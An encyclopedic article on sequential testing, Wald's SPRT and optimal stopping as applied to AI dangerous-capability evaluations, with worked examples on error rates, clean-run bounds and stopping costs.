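# Sequential testing and optimal stopping in AI capability assessments

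## Fixed samples, running tests and the error that comes from peeking

Sequential testing is a branch of statistics in which the decision to stop collecting data depends on the data already collected. Abraham Wald developed its modern theory for testing military equipment during the Second World War, as Armitage recounts in the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*. Drug researchers and website operators have since adopted it. Optimal stopping is the related problem of deciding when one more observation is no longer worth the time and resources it takes. Both now apply to assessing AI systems, in which developers, government institutes and outside auditors test a model on many tasks to learn what it can do.

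Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts before an AI capability assessment begins, and the number can be large. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each. Asking every question five times takes a million calls to a single model. In some tests of agents, where the model works through many steps with tools, a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on reducing the amount of testing.

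Suppose a developer has agreed to add safeguards if its model can complete a certain kind of task more than half the time. An evaluator must say whether the model passes that threshold, and can pay for 100 attempts.

### The parts of a single test

An item is one question or task in the test, and a trial is one attempt by a model at one item, scored once. This evaluator can run at most 100 trials, which could be 100 items tried once each or 20 items tried five times each. The success rate is the long-run share of trials that the model passes. The evaluator can only estimate it, because a model with a success rate of 55% or of 65% could easily pass 59 of 100 trials.

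The null hypothesis is the claim that the evaluator keeps unless the data are strong evidence against it, here that the success rate is 50%. The alternative hypothesis is the claim that the test should be able to detect if it is true, say that the success rate is 60%. Suppose the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis if the model passes at least 59 of the 100 trials. A model whose success rate is exactly 50% passes that many by luck 4.4% of the time. This is the false positive rate, written α, and by convention testers usually keep it to 5% or less. A result that meets the cut-off is called "significant at the 5% level".

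Power is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. A model with a success rate of 60% reaches 59 passes in about 62% of runs, so the test has about 62% power against that alternative and misses such a model about 38% of the time (the type II error rate, β). Raising the power to 80% would take roughly 150 trials. Distinguishing a success rate of 51% from one of 50% with the same power would take about 15,000.

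*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes the usual way to plan a fixed-sample test, in which the investigator sets the sample size in advance and applies the test once, at the end. The investigator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, a significance level and the desired power, and a formula gives the sample size. The significance level in that formula assumes that the investigator applies the test only once.

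The likelihood ratio, another measure of evidence, is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When the hypotheses are pass rates of 60% and 50%, each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Seven passes and three failures give 1.2⁷ × 0.8³, or about 1.8, which is weak evidence for the higher rate. The evaluator's cut-off of 59 passes in 100 corresponds to a ratio of about 5. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the evaluator tracks this ratio as results come in.

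### What repeated looks do to the error rate

Results arrive one by one, and the evaluator may well want to check them before the test is finished. The lecture notes *Early Stopping* give two reasons for stopping early, which are that observations cost money and that the next experiment can start sooner. Suppose the evaluator checks after 50 trials, using the ordinary 5% cut-off of 32 passes for a sample of that size. If the model has at least 32 passes, the evaluator stops testing and declares the threshold passed. Otherwise, testing continues to 100 trials, where the original cut-off of 59 passes applies.

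A model with a success rate of 50% reaches 32 passes in the first 50 trials 3.2% of the time. It reaches either the halfway or the final cut-off 6.3% of the time, compared with 4.4% for the single test at the end. The rate is higher because a false alarm can now occur at either look, and one at the first look ends the test. More than half of the false alarms at the halfway look would have disappeared by the hundredth trial if the evaluator had continued.

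Peeking means checking an ordinary fixed-sample test repeatedly and stopping when the result looks significant. It raises the false positive rate, but by less than running the same number of unrelated tests would, because successive looks at one growing sample share most of their data and tend to give the same result. Ten unrelated tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 40% of the time. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe calculated the effect of peeking in 1969. For a two-sided 5% test on continuous measurements with equally spaced looks, Pocock's table puts the false positive rate at 8% after two looks, 14% after five and 19% after ten.

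Pass/fail scores behave slightly differently when the tester checks the results after every trial. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* also reproduces the 1969 figures for that case.

| Looks at the 5% level | False positive rate, continuous measurements | False positive rate, pass/fail, one look per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 14% | 0% |
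| 10 | 19% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 25% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53% | |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The zeros appear because even five passes out of five have a two-sided probability of 6.25% under a fair coin, so no result can be significant before the sixth trial. After that the error climbs. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) checked the pass/fail figures with 10,000 simulated runs per setting and got 17.3% at 50 trials, 22.7% at 100 and 26.4% at 150. The lower figures in the pass/fail column don't apply to an evaluator who checks results after every batch of 100 trials, because batch totals of that size behave much like continuous measurements, and ten such looks raise the error to nearly 20%.

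With no limit on the number of looks, a false rejection becomes certain. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, considered a test of whether the mean of a series of measurements is zero. After n observations, the experimenter rejects zero if their sum exceeds a√n, where a is a constant. Setting a at 3.09 gives a single test a false positive rate of one in a thousand. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how large random sums become, the sum repeatedly reaches about √(2n log log n). Dividing this by √n gives √(2 log log n), which grows without limit and eventually exceeds 3.09 or any other constant.

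As a rough argument, suppose an evaluator looks at the results after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 observations, and so on. Nine-tenths of the data at each look are new, so each look is close to a fresh test with its own chance of a false alarm. If the looks continue forever, one will eventually produce a false alarm. The probability of this grows very slowly with the number of observations, which is why a thousand equally spaced looks raise it to only 53%.

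Robbins illustrated the practice with an unscrupulous experimenter and an unwary statistician, and added that "the two are often the same person". The statistician Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to reach a foregone conclusion", a phrase that *Optional stopping in data collection* (Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, 2013) also uses.

This can happen without dishonesty. Pocock describes a survey of 40 cancer trials: 34 had specified the number of patients in advance, yet 33 had analysed their results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question on stopping rules had none. In the AI literature, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *CONSOL* of Adaptive Consistency, a method that keeps asking a model the same question until one answer seems dominant, because its stopping rule does not account for repeated looks.

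*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that peeking raises power along with the false positive rate, because a real effect also gets several chances to reach significance. But the tester reports a 5% false positive rate when the actual rate is higher.

Some statisticians reject this way of counting. On the likelihood view, which Armitage describes, inferences do not depend on the stopping rule. 59 passes in 100 trials give a likelihood ratio of about 5 whether or not anyone looked at the halfway point. That is correct, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has undertaken to flag no more than 5% of the models that sit exactly at the threshold, because extra looks change how often such models are flagged. *Doing Bayesian Data Analysis* simulated coin flips under two Bayesian stopping rules, with a check after every flip, and the false alarm rate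 levelled off at around 20–25%, well below 100% but still far above 5%.

### What a sequential design has to state

A sequential test avoids the problem by accounting for the looks in its error calculation, for instance by using a stricter threshold at each one. This only works if the tester sets the rules before seeing data. In 1974, McPherson insisted that a trial's protocol should state the number and timing of the planned looks, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recall in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article*. Some later methods allow a look at any time, but they also need a rule set at the start.

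The design must specify the quantity that the tester will watch, such as the number of passes, a likelihood ratio or the width of an interval, as well as the limits at which testing ends and the decision attached to each. In the example, crossing an upper limit might mean "over the threshold, add safeguards" and crossing a lower one "not over the threshold", while anything in between means another trial. *Early Stopping* notes that sequential tests in general have three possible decisions at each look, while a fixed-sample test has two.

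Most designs also need a maximum length. A sequential test can be short on average and still run very long in an individual case, and Armitage notes that this variability may be a serious drawback. An evaluator with money for 100 trials therefore has to specify in advance what happens if neither limit has been crossed by the end of them. Reporting "undecided" is legitimate, and so is picking whichever limit is nearer, provided that the error calculation includes this rule.

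### Stopping for a decision and stopping for an estimate

Armitage distinguishes two purposes of a sequential investigation, testing a hypothesis with stated error rates and estimating a quantity to a stated precision. They call for different stopping rules, and enough data for one may not be enough for the other. If a model passes 45 of its first 50 trials, it almost certainly succeeds more than half the time, but its success rate is still quite uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. If a model's true success rate is 51%, about a thousand trials are enough to estimate it to within three percentage points, but the evaluator still won't know whether it is above 50%.

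Stopping as soon as the data support a conclusion also distorts the estimate. Sampling ends when the results happen to look extreme, so the share of passes at that point tends to overstate the true rate. Doing Bayesian Data Analysis compared four stopping rules in simulations of coin flips. One rule stopped at a significant result and two stopped at a Bayesian decision, and all three overestimated the coin's bias when the coin was biased. The fourth stopped once the 95% credible interval (a range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the data and a prior) was narrower than 0.08, and its estimates showed no noticeable bias. Political pollsters similarly sample until the margin of error is small enough, and the public would rightly object if they sampled until one candidate was ahead.

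Nordin and Schultzberg (2024), in *Precision-based designs for sequential randomized experiments*, studied experiments that compare two groups. They proved that if the experimenter stops when the confidence interval reaches a chosen width, ordinary intervals keep their stated coverage and the false positive rate does not rise. This stopping rule depends on how noisy the estimate is, not on its direction. The proof is for large samples and, strictly, holds only in the limit as the target width shrinks to zero.

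With pass/fail scores the separation is less clean, because the noise depends on the success rate. An interval 0.08 wide takes about 600 trials when the success rate is near 50%, but a little over 200 when it is near 90%. Low success rates also need fewer trials, so a run of early failures narrows the interval quickly. This matters a good deal when the purpose is to find a rare success.

In easy cases, estimating a score precisely also takes more test items than reaching a verdict. Ling and colleagues note that sequential methods save effort by stopping once a comparison is settled, but that two closely matched models may still need almost the full benchmark.

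### Independence and exchangeability

Every error rate so far assumes that the trials are independent. Trials are independent if, for a given success rate, knowing the result of one doesn't help the tester predict the next, as with coin flips. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) puts independence first among the assumptions of its method for evaluating models.

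Repeated trials of the same item often break the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose the evaluator spends the 100 trials on 20 items, five times each, and the model either always passes or always fails a given item. The trials then give only 20 independent results. If the model can solve exactly half of all items of this kind, it will clear the cut-off of 59 passes whenever at least 12 of the 20 sampled items are solvable. That happens 25% of the time even without peeking, compared with 4.4% in the plan. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. Pilditch therefore treats trials as nested within items, and items within tasks.

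Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that every ordering of the same results be equally probable. Suppose a model can solve five of the ten items in a benchmark, and the items are presented in random order. If it passes the first item, four solvable items remain among nine, so the chance of passing the second drops from 5/10 to 4/9. The trials are not independent, but they are exchangeable because each item is equally likely to appear in any position.

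Random item order matters far more when a test can stop early than when its sample is fixed. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items arranged from easy to hard, and the model passes 90% of the first hundred and 10% of the second. A full run gives 50% in any order. A sequential test that starts with the easy items gets about 18 passes in the first 20 trials and may well stop there with the wrong answer. Pilditch therefore requires a random item order as well as exchangeability within each group of items. The evaluator has to switch shuffling on in Inspect, the evaluation software that the Institute's tool works with.

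When test items are run in random order, an evaluator can draw conclusions about the full set from a partial run. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) compares two pairs of older language models on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, after dividing the items into ten groups for each pair. The comparison uses only the first 161 items from each group, though a group could hold up to 2,627. Because the order is random, a running measure of evidence called an e-process can support a conclusion about accuracy on the full group. Shuffling the items doesn't stop later trials from differing from earlier ones if the provider updates the model halfway through the run or an agent carries notes from one trial into the next.

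## Ruling out a dangerous capability with Wald's sequential test

An evaluator can show that a model can break into a computer network by recording one successful run. Showing that it can't takes many failed attempts, and even then the evaluator can conclude only that the model's success rate is below some level. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out the statistics of such claims. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi point out that regulations and developers' own commitments increasingly call for tests of dangerous capabilities before release, but current practice rarely yields rigorous evidence that a model lacks a capability.

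A success here is a trial in which the model completes the dangerous task. The evaluator picks a safety threshold p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. The null hypothesis is that the success rate is p₀ or higher, and the evaluator rejects it only if the successes are too few to be plausible at that rate. A false positive in this one-sided test therefore means clearing a model that has the dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also use Wald's SPRT to derive a sequential version that gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

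### Clean runs and the rule of three

Suppose the threshold is 5%. A model that succeeds exactly 5% of the time fails 59 trials in a row with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%, so an evaluator who sees 59 failures and no successes can put the success rate below 5% with 95% confidence. More generally, n failures in a row put the success rate below roughly 3/n at the same confidence, because the natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is almost exactly 3. This is known as the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

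A test that allows no successes often fails models that are nearly harmless. A model with a 1% success rate is well under the threshold, yet it gets through 59 trials without a success only 55% of the time. The evaluator can raise that figure by running more trials and allowing a few successes. In each row below, the chance of clearing a model with a 5% success rate is just under 5%.

| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a 1% model |
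|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

Many evaluations have fewer trials than the first row lists. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. For example, a model with a 5% success rate fails all 20 trials of an evaluation 36% of the time. Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with success rates up to 14%, so an evaluation of that length can't show that the rate is below 5%.

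A single run is even weaker evidence. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measured how often AI agents do irreversible damage on 20 tasks. The most capable model did so on only one task, but a single audit run of that task would miss the damage 84% of the time. At that rate, an auditor needs 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

### How Wald set the limits

Wald devised the SPRT in 1943 at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, the group was trying to decide whether a batch of shells met its specification while testing as few as possible. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig had informally proposed sequential inspection in 1929. Wald's book on the theory appeared in 1947.

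The SPRT compares two success rates, so the evaluator needs a second rate besides the threshold. Let "capable" mean a success rate of 5% and "safe" a rate of 1%. After each trial the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio, here the probability of the results if the model is safe divided by their probability if it is capable. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and a success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. On the log scale, a failure adds 0.041 and a success subtracts 1.609, so one success cancels about 39 failures.

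If the evaluator clears the model once the ratio reaches an upper limit A, every sequence of results that ends in clearance is at least A times as probable for a safe model as for a capable one. Summed over all such sequences, the chance of clearing a safe model is therefore at least A times the chance of clearing a capable one. Let α be the tolerated chance of clearing a capable model, and β the tolerated chance of flagging a safe one. A test with these error rates clears safe models with probability 1 − β and capable ones with probability α, so A can be at most (1 − β)/α, and Wald set it equal to that. The same argument applied to flagging gives a lower limit of β/(1 − α).

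The limits depend only on the two error rates. With both at 5%, they are 19 and 1/19, or ±2.944 on the log scale. An evaluator who wanted to distinguish 0.1% from 0.02% would use the same limits, but each failure would move the ratio much less.

Wald's formulas are exact only if the ratio lands exactly on a limit, but in practice it overshoots. An evaluator can guarantee that the chance of clearing a capable model is at most 5% by setting the upper limit at 1/α, which is 20. In this example, that adds one trial if the model fails every task.

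### A worked example

The evaluator can clear the model after 72 failures in a row at the earliest (2.944 divided by 0.041, rounded up). One success moves the earliest possible clearance to trial 112, and two successes move it to trial 152. Two successes within the first eight trials are enough to flag the model, as are three within the first 48.

Wald calculated the test's expected length using a result now known as Wald's identity. If a process takes independent steps of the same kind until a stopping rule ends it, the average total equals the average number of steps multiplied by the average step. For a safe model, the average step is 0.99 × 0.0412 − 0.01 × 1.609, or 0.0247. The ratio ends near +2.944 in 95% of runs and near −2.944 in the other 5%, so the average total is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0247 gives an average of 107 trials. For a capable model, the average step is −0.0413 and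 the average total is −2.65, which gives 64 trials.

In symbols, with a and b for the logarithms of the upper and lower limits:

expected trials if safe ≈ [(1 − β)a + βb] / (average step if safe)

expected trials if capable ≈ [αa + (1 − α)b] / (average step if capable)

When the success rate is about 2.5%, the average step is zero, so the ratio has no drift and reaches a limit only by chance. A version of the identity that uses squared steps gives an average of about 131 trials at this rate.

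These figures are somewhat too low, because a success moves the ratio by 1.609 and can carry it far past the lower limit. An exact calculation that follows every possible path of the ratio gives the longer averages below. The last column is for the 181-trial fixed-sample test from the earlier table, the shortest that keeps both error rates under 5%.

| True success rate | SPRT: average trials, Wald's formula | SPRT: average trials, exact | SPRT: chance of clearance | Fixed test of 181: chance of clearance |
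|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 113 | 97% | 96% |
| 2.5% | 131 | 158 | 54% | 53% |
| 5% | 64 | 79 | 5% | 5% |

The two tests reach almost the same verdicts, and the SPRT needs 38% fewer trials when the model is safe. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar reduction of up to 40%. For capable models the reduction is 56%, but partly because the fixed test runs longer than it needs to. Its verdict is settled at the fifth success, so the evaluator can stop there without changing any error rate. A model that succeeds on 5% of trials reaches that point after about 98 trials on average, and compared with this shortened test, the SPRT needs only about a fifth fewer trials.

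### What the optimality theorem guarantees

In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer trials on average, whether the model is safe or capable. This result is unusually strong, since the best test in one case might have been worse in the other. But it covers only models whose success rate is exactly one of the two chosen values.

When the true rate lies between the two rates being tested, the SPRT can take longer on average than a fixed test. In the example, its average stays below the fixed test's sample size of 181 even at the worst rate, but it would not with much stricter error limits. For continuous measurements with both error limits at 0.1%, the average at the midpoint is about 25% longer than the fixed test.

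The theorem also concerns the average number of trials, and there is no upper limit on the length of a single run. Even among safe models with a rate of 1%, about 13% would need more than the 181 trials of the fixed test.

An evaluator with money for 100 trials can clear a model only if it has no success in the first 72. A safe model meets this condition 48% of the time, and about half of all runs on a safe model end without a verdict. Choosing the nearer limit at the cap usually has a negligible effect on the error rates if the cap is at least twice the test's expected length, according to TU Berlin, but a tighter cap calls for new limits. Here, forcing a decision at trial 100 would clear models with up to two successes and raise the chance of a wrong clearance from 5% to about 12%. A fixed test of 93 trials that allows one success would be better, because it clears 76% of safe models and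 keeps the chance of a wrong clearance at 5%.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways to shorten the test drives that manufacturers need for driver-assistance systems. The standard test allows no hazardous events, such as unintended braking, over a set distance. They calculated that, with a 1% chance of accepting an unsafe system, the SPRT could accept a system after a shorter clean drive only if the tester tolerated failing good systems more than 92% of the time. Similarly, in the example above, the SPRT needs 72 clean trials, while the test that allows no successes needs 59.

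The SPRT lets the tester continue after a hazardous event, but the drive is longer. In the standard test, such an event means failure and the tester has to start over, because extending the drive would be peeking.

Betschinske and colleagues also warn about the choice of the two rates. The error limits hold exactly only if the true rate equals one of them. The limits also cover every system worse than acceptable, but only if both rates are no higher than the acceptable rate, a condition that an earlier proposal for cars broke. The worked example is sound for a threshold of 5%. If the policy threshold were 1%, a model with a rate of 2.5% would exceed it, but the evaluator would still clear the model 54% of the time.

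The SPRT also assumes that trials are independent, and TU Berlin cautions that applying the standard limits to correlated data can produce error rates orders of magnitude above the target. Chess engine testers use a generalised SPRT, which handles hypotheses that two success rates don't fully describe.

### Regression tests for agents

Software developers face a milder version of the same problem when they check whether a change to an agent's prompt, tools or underlying model has made it worse, since each trial costs money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the SPRT to such regressions. The null hypothesis is that the agent's pass rate is still at or above a required level, and the alternative is that it has fallen by at least a set amount. The developer stops testing with a verdict of "pass" or "fail" when the log likelihood ratio crosses a limit, and the wider framework also allows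 the verdict "inconclusive".

Bhardwaj's worked example compares a pass rate of 90% with one of 80%, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a regression. A fixed-length test needs 109 trials. The paper gives the sequential test an expected length of 52 trials for an unchanged agent and 34 for one that has regressed, but its own formula gives about 54 in both cases. By that formula, the sequential test saves about half the trials whether or not the agent has regressed.

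The saving was larger in the experiments. Across four models and three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and coding), the SPRT always stopped after 22 trials, compared with 100 for the fixed test, a saving of 78%. But this was the easiest possible case. Every agent passed every trial, and the rule needs exactly 22 straight passes to choose a pass rate of 100% over one of 90%. Because no pass rate regressed, the experiments could not show whether the SPRT would have caught a regression. Bhardwaj lists tests with deliberately induced regressions as future work.

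One of Bhardwaj's proposals, the "warm start", would be risky when testing for dangerous capabilities. The developer begins the ratio at a value based on tests of an earlier version, which saves trials if the two versions behave alike. If they don't, as when the new model has gained a dangerous capability, the old results mislead and the error rate can grow by a factor of up to e raised to the size of the head start. A head start of 1.6, about the weight of one success in the worked example, could multiply the error rate by five.

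### Several capabilities at once

Evaluators usually test for more than one dangerous capability, and each test is another chance of a wrong clearance. Bonferroni's correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide, divides the error limit by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities and an overall limit of 5%, each test gets 0.5%. At a threshold of 5%, the clean run that an evaluator needs for each capability then grows from 59 trials to 104, and the shortest clearance under the SPRT grows from 72 trials to 128.

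Simes's method uses the p-value of each test, which is the chance of seeing so few successes if the rate were at the threshold. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with 2α/m, and so on up to α. If any p-value is under its limit, the evaluator rejects the hypothesis that all m capabilities are present. This is less strict than Bonferroni's correction, but it shows only that at least one capability is absent, which doesn't much help someone decide whether to release a model. To rule out particular capabilities, the evaluator needs an extension of the method.

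A developer needs a correction if it makes ten separate public statements and wants all of them to be right. It doesn't need one if it will release the model only after clearing all ten capabilities, because a wrong release would then require wrongly clearing every capability the model has, and the chance of that is already at most 5%.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks in uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people to do harm. The usual null hypothesis in these studies is that the model makes no difference, so a stricter significance threshold makes danger harder to detect. When the null hypothesis is that the capability is present, as it is for Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, a stricter threshold is more cautious because it makes the model harder to clear. For uplift studies, the paper recommends equivalence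 testing, in which researchers may call a model safe only if the data show that its effect lies within bounds they set beforehand. Researchers must therefore show that the model is safe, as in the one-sided test, but they test an effect size instead of a success rate.

### How much a clean result can prove

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the likelihood ratio to calculate how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Her "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk under a fixed testing budget. For a test that looks for harmful outputs, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a run with none. If the harm rate is p under elevated risk and p/2 under acceptable risk, n clean trials shift the odds in favor of acceptable risk by a factor of [(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]ⁿ.

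AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If elevated risk means a harm rate of 1%, a clean run on AdvBench shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of about 14. If it means a rate of 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, which is very weak evidence. For the rarest harms, the test needs an impractically large number of prompts.

| Harm rate under elevated risk | Clean trials to keep wrong clearance under 5% | Clean trials to shift the odds tenfold |
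|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur compared eight widely used test suites with these requirements. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so the suites are mostly adequate for harms that occur at a rate of 1% but far too small for rare ones. The harm rates are assumptions, since developers have published few estimates, but the suites fall so far short for rare harms that this uncertainty matters little.

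Sequential testing still takes many trials when successes are rare. If a capable model succeeds on 0.1% of trials and a safe one on 0.02%, the SPRT with 5% error rates needs about 3,700 consecutive failures to clear a model. By Wald's formula, it takes an average of about 5,500 trials on a safe model, compared with about 9,150 for a fixed-length test. The saving is still about 40%, but the test needs about fifty times as many trials as it would if both success rates were fifty times higher.

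Kaur also finds that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a run with a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, the two carry equal weight at a harm rate of about 0.13%, and at 1% the clean run carries 1.4 times as much. At 1%, though, an elevated-risk model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, so a single one is also evidence of safety. A single harmful output is evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than a clean run, only when the harm rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

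One skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that a red-team campaign, in which an expert adapts each attempt to the results of the last, would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable. The same shift would take roughly 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five failures in a row would shift the odds by less than ninefold. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, an evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur found that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

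A campaign of a hundred linked prompts counts as one trial. If a benchmark has 25 prompts per template, with a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user would get one.

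### Showing that a capability is present

Evidence that a capability is present accumulates much faster than evidence that it is absent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy, whose builders had reviewed the network's security and deliberately planted no way in. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a public user could get from them.

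Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault halted its twelfth, and the control model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Under the SPRT from the worked example, two successes in the first two trials would have ended the test, so the other ten runs weren't needed to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this at all. They do help show how reliably it succeeds, because 12 successes in 12 runs put its success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. A mixed record can also show that a model has a capability. In earlier tests, AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved a range called Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before,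 in 3 of 10 attempts. That puts its success rate above about 9%.

One success is enough to show that a capability exists, if the success is genuine. A faulty scoring program or a leaked solution could produce a false one, so Kaur gives full weight only to a harmful output that the tester has reproduced. If a procedure produces false successes with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε. No number of failures can provide equally strong evidence that the model is incapable, because a model that is capable only under rare conditions fails almost as often as an incapable one.

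The control model's failures are correspondingly weak evidence. Twelve failures in 12 runs would leave open any success rate up to 22%. More runs without a success could lower that bound, but only for Zero Energy and for the tools and prompts that the model had. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a guarantee for a whole family of them in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, and show that the number of tests needed depends on how much the environments differ. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability at all, since a better prompt or tool might raise the same model's success rate.

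## Deciding when another trial is worth its cost

The SPRT in the previous section used conventional error limits of 5%. In optimal stopping theory, the evaluator derives the limits from four numbers: a prior (the probability before testing that the model is capable), the cost of a trial, the loss from a wrong clearance, and the loss from a needless restriction (safeguards on a model that didn't need them). After each trial, the evaluator compares the expected loss from stopping now with the expected loss from running another trial and making the best decisions from then on. Testing ends when the expected loss from stopping is no greater than the expected loss from continuing.

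Running another trial takes money, and it can also take effort away from other tests. Pilditch notes that evaluators can redirect effort from tasks where a model's performance is already clear to rare events and tasks at the edge of the model's ability, where uncertainty matters most for safety.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability succeeds in half its trials, and one without it never succeeds. The loss is 1 for each trial, 100 for a wrong clearance and 20 for a needless restriction. Without testing, clearing the model has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and restricting it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the best immediate decision is to restrict.

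If the evaluator does test, the first success is enough to conclude that the model is capable, because only a capable model can succeed. The evaluator still has to decide how many failures in a row are enough to clear the model. The odds that the model is capable start at 1 to 4 and halve with each failure, reaching 1 to 8 after one failure and 1 to 64 after four.

Backward induction starts with the last possible decision and works back to the first. Suppose the evaluator can run at most six trials. After six failures, testing must stop, and clearing the model has an expected loss of 0.39. After five failures, clearing it has an expected loss of 0.78, while a sixth trial would cost 1 and still leave an expected loss of about 0.39, for a total of 1.39. The evaluator should therefore stop after five failures if testing gets that far. The evaluator can then use this result to calculate whether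 a fifth trial is worthwhile after four failures, and so on back to the start. The losses below exclude the cost of trials already run, since no decision can recover it.

| Failures so far | Chance that the model is capable | Expected loss if testing stops | Expected loss if testing continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 16.00 (restrict) | 4.83 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.11 (clear) | 4.25 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 5.88 (clear) | 3.44 |
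| 3 | 3.0% | 3.03 (clear) | 2.52 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 1.54 (clear) | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.78 (clear) | 1.39 |

The best rule is to restrict the model at its first success and clear it after four straight failures. This rule has an expected loss of about 4.8, compared with 16 for deciding immediately. Trials contribute 3.6 to the loss under this rule, and wrong clearances contribute 1.25.

Most of the improvement comes from running a sensible number of trials. A fixed test of four trials has an expected loss of 5.25, only 0.4 more than the sequential rule's, because stopping early saves trials only when the model is capable.

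A larger budget would not change the answer, because after five failures even a perfect test would save only 0.78, which is less than the cost of a trial. Stopping is certainly right once perfect information would cost more than it is worth, a criterion that *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies to searches for relevant documents. However, an evaluator who waits to meet this criterion can test for too long. After four failures, perfect information is worth 1.54, but a real trial is worth only 0.77 because it exposes a capable model only half the time, so the evaluator should already have stopped.

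### Why a tenfold loss adds only three trials

If the loss from a wrong clearance rises from 100 to 1,000, the best rule requires seven straight failures instead of four. Each extra failure halves the remaining risk, so three more reduce it eightfold, which nearly offsets the tenfold increase in loss. A hundredfold increase would add only six or seven trials to the original four.

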